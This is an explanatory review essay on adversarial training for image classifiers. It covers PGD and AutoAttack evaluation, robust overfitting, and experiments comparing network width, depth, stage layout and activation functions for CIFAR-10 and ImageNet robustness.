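# Does adversarial training need extra parameters, and should they go into width, depth or activation functions?

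## Adversarial training and what a network's capacity means

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. A network that classifies photographs very accurately can still fail on one that has been altered too slightly for people to notice. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. At each stage of learning, adversarial training generates these examples against the current network and trains it to classify them correctly. It remains the main defence in use. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), all the competitive entries on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, rely on it.

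Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and it may also require a larger network. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that a network must be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumed this and asked where to put the extra parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most earlier work had added them to width (more channels per layer) or depth (more layers). Dai and colleagues added one or two to the activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to the input of each unit.

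### The objective and one step of training

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies an image x. An adversarial example for x is a valid image z, within a distance ε of x, that the classifier assigns to a different class. The number ε is called the perturbation limit, and distance usually means the largest change to any single colour value. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

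Small changes can do this much damage because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a single unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move the sum by about 96m while changing each colour value by no more than about 3% of its range.

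Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct class of image x, δ for the change to the image, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss small even under that change (the outer minimum).

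Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step goes like this. The program draws a batch of images, often 128, and gives each a random starting change within the limit. It then computes, for every colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

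$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

The projection moves any value outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value. For example, a colour value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105, two upward steps of size 2 would bring it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10; Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used ten in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. After the last step, the program holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights on them, as in ordinary training. It then computes new attacks for the next batch against the updated network.

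Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack makes each weight update take roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Danskin's theorem guarantees that updating the weights at the worst-case image lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is continuously differentiable. Adversarial training with PGD doesn't fully meet these conditions, because PGD finds only approximate worst cases and the most common activation function has a kink. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily anyway.

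A popular variant called TRADES minimises the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the unaltered and altered images. The two methods behave alike in most experiments, with an exception described below.

### Counting parameters in the standard networks

Two networks recur in this literature, ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10. Both are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced the WRN family, whose names give each network's depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the thin design the paper started from.

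A WRN has a small first layer followed by three stages, each a group of layers that work at one image resolution. With a width multiplier of k, the stages have 16k, 32k and 64k channels. WRN-28-10 has k = 10, so its stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. Each of its stages contains four blocks of two convolutional layers.

A standard 3 × 3 convolutional layer connects each input channel to each output channel with nine weights, so a layer with C channels in and C channels out has 9C² weights. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the number of weights. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's 40-layer networks, the parameter count rises from 0.6 million to 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million as the width multiplier goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

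Extending depth adds fewer parameters than extending width. In a network with k = 10, one more block in each stage adds six layers and 2 × 9 × (160² + 320² + 640²) weights, or about 9.7 million, however deep the network already is. The published counts for 16, 22 and 28 layers (17.1, 26.8 and 36.5 million) rise by that amount each time. Most of the added weights are in the last stage, which by the same arithmetic holds about three quarters of the weights in WRN-28-10.

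Learnable activation functions add far fewer parameters. Dai and colleagues shared theirs across all layers, so the whole network gained only one or two. One extra channel inside a block in the last stage of WRN-28-10 takes 5,760 weights to compute and another 5,760 to feed into the next layer. If two shared activation parameters noticeably improve robustness, the increase in parameter count cannot explain the improvement.

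The three standard activation functions have no adjustable parameters. In the table, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Activation curvature is the largest absolute value of an activation function's second derivative.

| Activation function | Formula | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 2 | Activation curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
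| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 2 | unbounded (kink at 0) |
| SiLU | x · σ(x) | −0.27 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.5 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.25 |

All three are close to the identity for large positive inputs and to zero for large negative ones. They differ in the middle, where SiLU dips below zero and Softplus stays above it. A parametric activation function includes an adjustable number in such a formula, such as α in x · σ(αx), which training can set along with the weights.

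### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without any attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 had a clean accuracy of 84.85% and a robust accuracy of only 50.80%. Its clean accuracy was about eleven points lower than the roughly 96% that Zagoruyko and Komodakis had reached with the same architecture and ordinary training.

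Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and it is only an upper bound because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. For years the usual test was PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why PGD can badly overstate robustness: its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and the cross-entropy loss it normally maximizes. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any classification, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large.

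Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

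Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while one competing defence fell from 31.4% to zero. PGD can also overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained networks. One that Gowal and colleagues trained with a modified loss scored 71.08% against 20-step PGD but 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks. This risk seems especially relevant to activation functions, because changing the activation function changes the gradients that PGD follows, so a comparison of them that uses PGD alone deserves some suspicion.

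RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack, including the 98 CIFAR-10 models at a limit of 8/255 that *VanillaBench* (2026) drew from the leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

### Robust overfitting and generated images

Adversarial training can lower a network's robust accuracy on test images if it runs too long. In ordinary deep learning, people tend to train for as long as they can, since test accuracy usually keeps improving or at least holds steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust test accuracy against PGD. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.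 They called this robust overfitting. It was far worse on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where further training of an already trained network reduced robust accuracy from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Wider networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards.

The most effective remedy was early stopping, which means setting some images aside and keeping the version of the network that does best on them under attack. With it, plain adversarial training matched the published result of TRADES, and Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all the newer algorithms. If two architectures overfit at different speeds and both are trained to the end, the difference in their final scores may therefore have little to do with which design is better.

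More training data also helps, and since about 2021 much of it has been artificial. A generative model learns to produce new images that resemble a given collection, and adversarial training uses these alongside the real ones. Dai and colleagues added six million generated images to the 50,000 real training images of CIFAR-10. The generative model had been trained only on CIFAR-10, so this added no new photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) includes a motivating experiment in which even crude samples from a simple statistical fit to each class could raise robust accuracy. Better images help more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer generative model to reach 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.58 points above the previous best. Any claim about network size has to state how much data the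 network had, because the amount of data alone can change the result more than many changes of architecture do.

### Three meanings of capacity

Papers on this subject constantly use the word "capacity", and they use it for at least three different things.

The simplest measure of capacity is the parameter count. It is popular because it is easy to state and compare, but it is only a proxy. For example, two linear layers in sequence with no activation function between them can compute only what a single linear layer could, however many weights they have.

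In that example, the extra layer does not enlarge the function class, the set of all functions that a network can compute as its parameters vary. Theorems about expressive power describe this class. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as desired, including one that resists adversarial examples, but that this does not establish whether training will find it. Likewise, an activation parameter enlarges the function class only if the existing weights could not already produce the same effect.

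Capacity can also mean how much data a network fits in practice with a given training procedure. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured this by training a network from scratch on larger and larger samples until it could no longer classify every training example correctly. Networks trained with standard optimisers often fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. The number also depended on choices that don't change the parameter count, including the optimiser and the activation function. Networks with ReLU fitted more examples than networks with sigmoid-type functions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) found a similar shortfall in the number of different combinations of active and inactive units that a network produces. The largest possible number grows exponentially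 with depth, but the average number in a freshly initialised network has a bound that does not depend on depth, and training did not change this much in the paper's experiments.

The clearest separation of these meanings in adversarial training comes from Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images completely random labels, so that a network could succeed only by memorising each image together with the permitted changes around it. They then trained a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. Plain adversarial training failed to converge, even when they adjusted the optimiser, the attack or the architecture. TRADES reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set, measured with ten-step PGD. Both runs used the same network, with the same parameter count and function class, so the network's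 size cannot explain why plain adversarial training failed.

Dong and colleagues traced plain adversarial training's failure to converge to unstable gradients. Small changes in the weights abruptly change the direction of the weight update. TRADES avoids this early on because it fits the unaltered images first. Plain adversarial training also converged when they started it on unaltered images and gradually shifted the objective's emphasis to the altered ones. By the end of that schedule the objective was the ordinary adversarial one, so the network had enough capacity for a solution even when plain adversarial training failed to find it.

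Random labels are an extreme case, and networks of this size have no such trouble with real ones. Still, the experiment suggests that when a small network fails under adversarial training, it may not be too small to represent a robust classifier. The training procedure may instead have missed one that the network could represent. A larger network or a different activation function could help in either case.

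## The case that adversarial training needs a larger network

The belief that robust networks must be large rests on a geometric argument and on experiments published between 2016 and 2020. In these experiments, larger networks usually did better under adversarial training, but the amount of improvement varied, and several of the experiments did not establish whether the smaller networks did worse because of their size.

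### Separating boxes instead of points

An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of a boundary, while a robust one must also do this for every permitted alteration of the image. If each colour value may change by up to a fixed amount, those alterations fill a box around the image. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that a straight line can separate two sets of points and still cut through the boxes around them. Separating the boxes then takes a more complicated boundary.

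Suppose grey images have only two pixels, class A contains the images (80, 110) and (120, 110), and class B contains (100, 100). The line on which the second pixel equals 105 separates the two classes. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8, each image becomes a box of possible images, and no straight line separates A's boxes from B's. The attacker can move A's images to (80, 102) and (120, 102). Any line that keeps both of these on A's side also keeps their midpoint, (100, 102), on A's side, and that midpoint lies inside B's box.

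A different rule classifies every point in all three boxes correctly. It assigns an image to class A whenever its first pixel differs from 100 by more than 10. A linear classifier cannot compute this rule, but a network with two ReLU units can, because |x − 100| = max(0, x − 100) + max(0, 100 − x).

So robustness can require a richer function class than ordinary accuracy does. This may not apply to photographs, since a network with millions of parameters may already be rich enough. The argument also does not give the number of parameters needed, which later theorems tried to bound from below.

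### Doubling a small network and widening a large one

Mądry and colleagues first tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They started with a tiny network that had a convolutional layer with 2 filters (each filter produces one channel), another with 4, and a hidden layer of 8 units. They then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. The perturbation limit was 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

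Adversarial training against PGD made the smallest networks assign every image to a single class, although ordinary training worked on networks of the same size. Mądry and colleagues concluded that when a network has too little capacity, training it to fit altered images worsens its performance on unaltered ones. As they enlarged the network, the training loss under attack fell.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights. They trained each on unaltered images, on PGD and on a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every colour value by the full limit at once. These are the test accuracies at a limit of 8/255:

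| Trained on | Width | No attack | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered images | ten times | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| One-step attack | ten times | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | ten times | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Widening the network did not make up for a weak training attack, since both networks trained on the one-step attack had zero accuracy against PGD. With PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.1 points. It also raised accuracy from 57.7% to 64.2% against attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the same network.

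Widening removed a similar share of the errors on unaltered images under both kinds of training, about 38% under adversarial training and 34% under ordinary training. The gain in clean accuracy was much larger than the 2.5 points under ordinary training mainly because the adversarially trained network had more errors to begin with. Under 20-step PGD, widening removed less than 4% of that network's errors.

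The lower training loss under attack means that the larger network fits the altered training images better. Test accuracy under attack measures how well the network generalises to new images, and a hundredfold increase in weights raised it by 2.1 points.

That figure probably understates the benefit of width. Mądry and colleagues evaluated their networks at the end of training, before Rice and colleagues had described robust overfitting. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later trained a WRN-32-10, the same wide design. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD peaked at 51.96% and fell to 46.73% by the end of training, so stopping early would have added about five points. A narrow network would probably gain less from early stopping, since a small convolutional network in the same paper overfitted less.

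### Width and depth on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already studied network size on ImageNet. They scaled the number of filters in every convolutional layer of Inception v3, a standard image classifier, by factors from 0.5 to 2. They trained each size once with adversarial training and once without. Clean accuracy rose with size in any case, so they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy.

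Without adversarial training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate network size. With adversarial training, it kept rising as the network grew, and at twice the normal width it came close to 1 against one-step attacks. Size helped consistently only when the network trained on adversarial examples, which makes the case stronger than a general finding that larger networks do better.

The study's weakness is that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks, and this training gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks. Under their strongest multi-step attack, at a perturbation limit of 16/255, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly and the ordinary one 0.7%. Larger networks still tended to have a higher ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy under multi-step attacks, with some exceptions, but none came near 1.

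They also made the network deeper by adding two blocks, and reported that the deeper network gained more from adversarial training, but their numbers are less clear. At a limit of 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy against one-step attacks from 27.2% to 74.5% in the original network and from 30.0% to 75.6% in the deeper one, so the deeper network gained fewer points (45.6 against 47.3). It did lose slightly less clean accuracy, 0.6 points instead of 0.8.

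Xie and Yuille (2019) provided better evidence for depth in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained only on images altered by 30-step PGD with a limit of 16/255, and tested with 2,000 steps. Each attack targeted one wrong class, chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Such an attack is easier to resist than one that succeeds with any wrong class, so the scores are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

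| Layers | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 42.2% | 62.1% |
| 200 | 43.8% | 63.5% |
| 338 | 44.6% | 65.4% |
| 518 | 46.2% | 66.7% |
| 638 | 46.7% | 67.2% |

Under adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Under ordinary training, the same change added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy, with almost no gain after 200 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training.

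This is the clearest evidence from the period that adversarial training can use more depth than ordinary training. The ratio of nearly five to one exaggerates the contrast, though, because an ordinary network that already classifies 78.9% of images correctly has less room to improve. The extra layers removed about 4% of the errors under attack and a little over 2% of the errors in ordinary training. Extra layers also helped less as the network got deeper. The first 186 added 2.4 points, and the next 300 added 2.1.

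Xie and Yuille also raised robust accuracy without adding parameters. One gain came from changing how they used batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch during training and stored averages at test time. Training with the stored averages for the last 10 of 110 passes through the training data raised the 152-layer network's robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. Halving the batch size, from 4,096 images to 2,048, then added 1.1 points. Together the two changes added 4.1 points, slightly more than the 4.0 gained by going from 152 layers to 518.

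The choice of training images mattered far more. When Xie and Yuille trained the 152-layer network on a mixture of altered and unaltered images, its robust accuracy was 20.9%. Training on altered images alone raised it to 39.2%. With a weaker, five-step training attack, robust accuracy was 0.0% for the mixture and 35.9% for altered images alone.

Kurakin and colleagues had earlier trained on multi-step attacks without any benefit, and suggested that success might take much larger models. But they too had mixed altered and unaltered images in each batch. Given Xie and Yuille's results, that mixture is at least as plausible an explanation for the failure as the size of the network, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different networks and settings.

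### Twelve sizes on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of sizes in this period. They trained twelve WRNs on CIFAR-10, varying depth and width independently, and tested them with a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone. They repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra photographs, taken from a larger collection and labelled by a separate classifier. Each cell gives robust accuracy without these photographs, then with them.

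| Layers | Width multiplier 10 | Width multiplier 15 | Width multiplier 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network, WRN-46-20, has about 260 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as the smallest, WRN-28-10. This increase raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points without the additional photographs and 2.7 points with them. Adding the photographs raised the accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 7.6 points, so it beat WRN-46-20 trained without them by about 5 points.

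Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, so small differences between sizes may be noise. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times without the additional photographs and found a spread of ±0.23 points. The gain from the smallest network to the largest is about ten times that, which is far too large to be noise, but some steps between neighbouring sizes are smaller than the spread. Without the additional photographs, widening WRN-28-15 to WRN-28-20 changed robust accuracy by 0.01 points, and widening WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-15 lowered it by 0.06.

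For the other eleven sizes, they trained two networks of each size and reported the one that did better on separate validation images. This slightly favours the larger networks, because the figure for WRN-28-10 is an average of ten runs. If ±0.23 is a standard deviation and the other sizes vary as much, the better of two runs would beat the average by about 0.13 points at most, which is far too small to change the overall trend.

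In the table, WRN-46-15 is deeper and narrower than WRN-28-20, but both have about 147 million parameters and took about five hours to train. The deeper network had 0.96 points more robust accuracy without the additional photographs and 0.66 points more with them. Both differences exceed the spread between runs, so robust accuracy does not depend on parameter count alone.

Here too, a change to the training procedure improved WRN-28-10 more than extra width did. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training added 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 from doubling its width.

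Gowal and colleagues then raised the best robust accuracy achieved with additional photographs by 6.35 points, and about half of the gain came from using a larger network. The previous best network, a WRN-28-10, had reached 59.53%. Their own WRN-28-10 reached 62.80% with TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU in place of ReLU, and a different selection and weighting of the photographs. Moving to WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters and is more than seven times as large, raised accuracy to 65.88%.

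That is still a substantial contribution from size, measured with 500,000 extra photographs and the training methods of 2020. Later scaling studies varied model size together with data and computation.

### Networks that do not fit their training images

Perhaps large networks do better because smaller ones cannot even fit the altered training images. Zhang and colleagues tracked training error on CIFAR-10 for networks of several sizes, including ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. Such networks easily fit the whole training set with ordinary training. After 100 passes of adversarial training with alterations limited to 8/255, they still made errors on the altered training images.

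This got much worse at a larger limit of 16/255, where ResNet-18 had trouble fitting even the unaltered training images. Zhang and colleagues attributed the problem to smoothing. A robust network has to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image, which they argued takes a lot of capacity because the neighbourhood's volume grows exponentially with the number of colour values in the image.

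Volume is a doubtful measure of difficulty. In the two-pixel example, a single threshold on |x − 100| classifies every point in all three boxes correctly, and it would need no more parameters if each image had a thousand more pixels that the rule didn't use. Difficulty depends on how complicated the boundary between the boxes has to be, which their volume does not determine.

The training errors are also weak evidence that the networks were too small. Zhang and colleagues found that adding many parameters reduced the error only modestly, which counts against the view that the networks lacked parameters. They acknowledged that longer training could also bring the error close to zero. Dong and colleagues found that a WRN-28-10 can memorise random labels under attack, so it should have enough capacity for the correct ones.

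Zhang and colleagues proposed using the network's limited capacity on the images that need it most. Their method counts how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network on each image, and gives more weight in training to images that take fewer steps. This raised the accuracy of WRN-32-10 under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% without enlarging the network. However, much of the gain may be an artefact of testing with PGD, because in their ResNet-18 experiments a different attack reduced both the reweighted networks and the ordinary adversarially trained one to around 40% accuracy. The result therefore does not show whether capacity was the constraint.

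### Whether small networks fail for lack of size

A network that ends up predicting a single class may be too small to do better under attack, or training may have got stuck before finding a better solution. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) analyses how the perturbation limit makes training harder, and its simplest example shows how each of these can happen.

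The illustration has one input, x = 1, one weight, θ, and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). Training lowers the loss by making θ negative. The weight starts at zero, where the classifier ignores its input. The table gives the slope of the loss when θ is just below zero, which determines how fast training makes θ more negative.

| Permitted change to x | Worst input when θ is negative | Slope of the loss just left of θ = 0 |
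|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

With a permitted change of 0.6, a good solution still exists, but training moves towards it less than half as fast. With a permitted change of 1.2, the attacker can push the input past zero. Any positive or negative θ then raises the loss, so the best choice is θ = 0, and the classifier gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens in linear classifiers generally once the permitted change is large enough.

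Their proof does not cover deep networks, whose loss has a more complicated shape. But the usual initialisation methods also start a deep network with weights close to zero, and their experiments showed a similar pattern. Larger perturbation limits made it harder for training to leave the region around its starting point, and some runs ended with a constant classifier.

The limit also makes the gradients less stable. In the illustration with a permitted change of 0.6, the worst input is 0.4 when θ is just below zero and 1.6 when it is just above. The slope therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at zero. For networks with a smooth loss, Liu and colleagues derived a general bound:

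$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le a\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon b$$

Here L_ε is the loss under attack, a measures how quickly the ordinary gradient changes with the weights, and b measures how quickly it changes with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second remains, so even a tiny update can change the gradient abruptly. The possible jump grows in proportion to ε. This fits the unstable gradients that Dong and colleagues observed when plain adversarial training failed on random labels.

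Liu and colleagues' remedy is to vary ε during training without changing the network. They increase ε from a small value during a warm-up, then vary it in cycles. This produced higher robust accuracy than a constant ε, without extra computation, and made the result less sensitive to the learning rate. Because the network was the same, some of the earlier shortfall must have come from optimisation rather than the network's size.

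The smallest MNIST networks may have collapsed because a constant classifier was the best they could represent, as in the illustration with a permitted change of 1.2. Or they may have been able to represent a robust solution that training at a fixed limit failed to reach. Enlarging the network could help in both cases, so the success of the larger MNIST networks does not show which explanation is correct.

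Mądry and colleagues trained their most robust MNIST network at a limit of 0.3, three times the limit in the doubling experiment. The network had 32 filters in its first layer, 64 in its second and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. They found that only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters were in use after training, each with a single non-zero weight. Followed by ReLU, such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x. It outputs zero for dark pixels, so small changes to them don't affect the rest of the network.

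The first layer of this solution needed only one more filter than the first layer of the network that began the doubling experiment. Its later layers were far larger, so the comparison does not prove that a tiny network could have been robust. Still, the finished network did not need most of the first-layer filters it started with. Mądry and colleagues also tried to build such features in by hand and skip adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Spare filters may be useful mainly during training, where they help find a solution that uses only a few of them. That is still a good reason to start with a large network when training from scratch.

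## The case that where width and depth are added matters more than how much

Parameter count was a poor guide to robustness in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues. Of two networks with about 147 million parameters each, the deeper and narrower one had almost a point more robust accuracy. From 2020 onwards, several groups investigated this difference by training hundreds of networks of different shapes. They argued that researchers were adding width and depth in the wrong places. Their papers use "capacity" to mean parameter count.

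### What width improves

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and gives the same answer under every permitted change. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured these two conditions separately. Clean accuracy measures the first. For the second, they defined perturbation stability as the share of images whose classification the attack cannot change. This share includes incorrect classifications, so a network that assigns every image to one class has perfect stability despite being almost useless.

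Training has to balance the two, and a number λ sets the balance:

$$\text{loss on the unaltered image} \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{increase in loss under attack}$$

With λ = 1, this is plain adversarial training. TRADES has the same structure with a slightly different second term, and its inventors recommended λ = 6. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WRNs of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tried six values of λ from 6 to 21. The table gives their results under 20-step PGD, first at the usual λ and then at the best λ for each width.

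| Width multiplier | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, clean accuracy rises with width but stability falls, and robust accuracy drops slightly from width 5 to width 10. Wu and colleagues concluded that a wider network needs a larger λ, and the best value rose from 9 to 12 to 18 as width increased. At those values, all three networks have a stability of about 72%, so the gain from width after retuning is almost entirely in clean accuracy.

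Older comparisons of network size often put the large network at a disadvantage, because adversarial training of wide networks is slow and researchers tuned λ on a small network and reused it on the large one. Wu and colleagues proposed a faster way to set λ for a wide network. They tune λ on a thin network, record the ratio between the two parts of the loss at the end of training, and then adjust λ continuously while training the wide network to keep that ratio. For WRN-34-10 this reached 56.46% in 50 GPU-hours, compared with 56.43% in 192 GPU-hours for trying all six values of λ. Under AutoAttack, the network trained with the faster method scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same size.

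The claim that width harms stability is weaker than the claim about λ, because stability also counts images that the network gets wrong no matter what the attacker does. At λ = 6, these images (stability minus robust accuracy) made up 21.5% of the test set at width 1 and 13.1% at width 10, a larger decline than the fall in stability itself. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the share that survived the attack was 62.7% at width 1 and 63.8% at width 10. Plain adversarial training at λ = 1 supports Wu and colleagues better, since the same share fell from 62.1% to 58.5%.

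The small loss of robust accuracy between widths 5 and 10 also depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested the same networks at λ = 6 with three other attacks, two of them from AutoAttack, and the width-10 network beat the width-5 network on all three, by 0.55 to 0.88 points.

Wu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the instability. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which its output can change with its input. If the loss has a constant of L near an image, an attacker with a perturbation limit of ε can raise the loss by at most εL. They proved that for a network of width m and depth H, this local constant is at most proportional to √(mH), so quadrupling the width doubles the bound. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. It gives only an upper limit, which can rise with width even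 if the constant itself does not. However, they did measure larger values in wider networks during training.

### A shallow last stage

WRN-34-10 has three stages of five blocks each. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training. The standard 5-5-5 arrangement ranked 45th by accuracy under 20-step PGD. The best was 9-7-1, and all of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters did worse than some with 20 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about six points.

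The 9-7-1 network has two more blocks than WRN-34-10 but only about half as many parameters (22.19 million), because blocks in later stages are much larger. A block has 0.46 million weights in the first stage, 1.84 million in the second and 7.37 million in the last. Going from WRN-34-10's 5-5-5 layout to 9-7-1 adds about 5.5 million weights to the first two stages and removes 29.5 million from the last.

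Parameter count in this experiment therefore mostly reflects the depth of the last stage. If blocks there reduce robustness, parameter count will seem unrelated to robustness even though blocks elsewhere help. When Huang, Wang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

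The 9-7-1 network has fewer parameters than WRN-34-10 but takes roughly 13% more computation. A block has four times as many weights as one in the stage before, but it applies them at a quarter as many positions in the image. A block therefore takes about the same amount of computation in every stage, and the 9-7-1 network has 17 blocks instead of 15.

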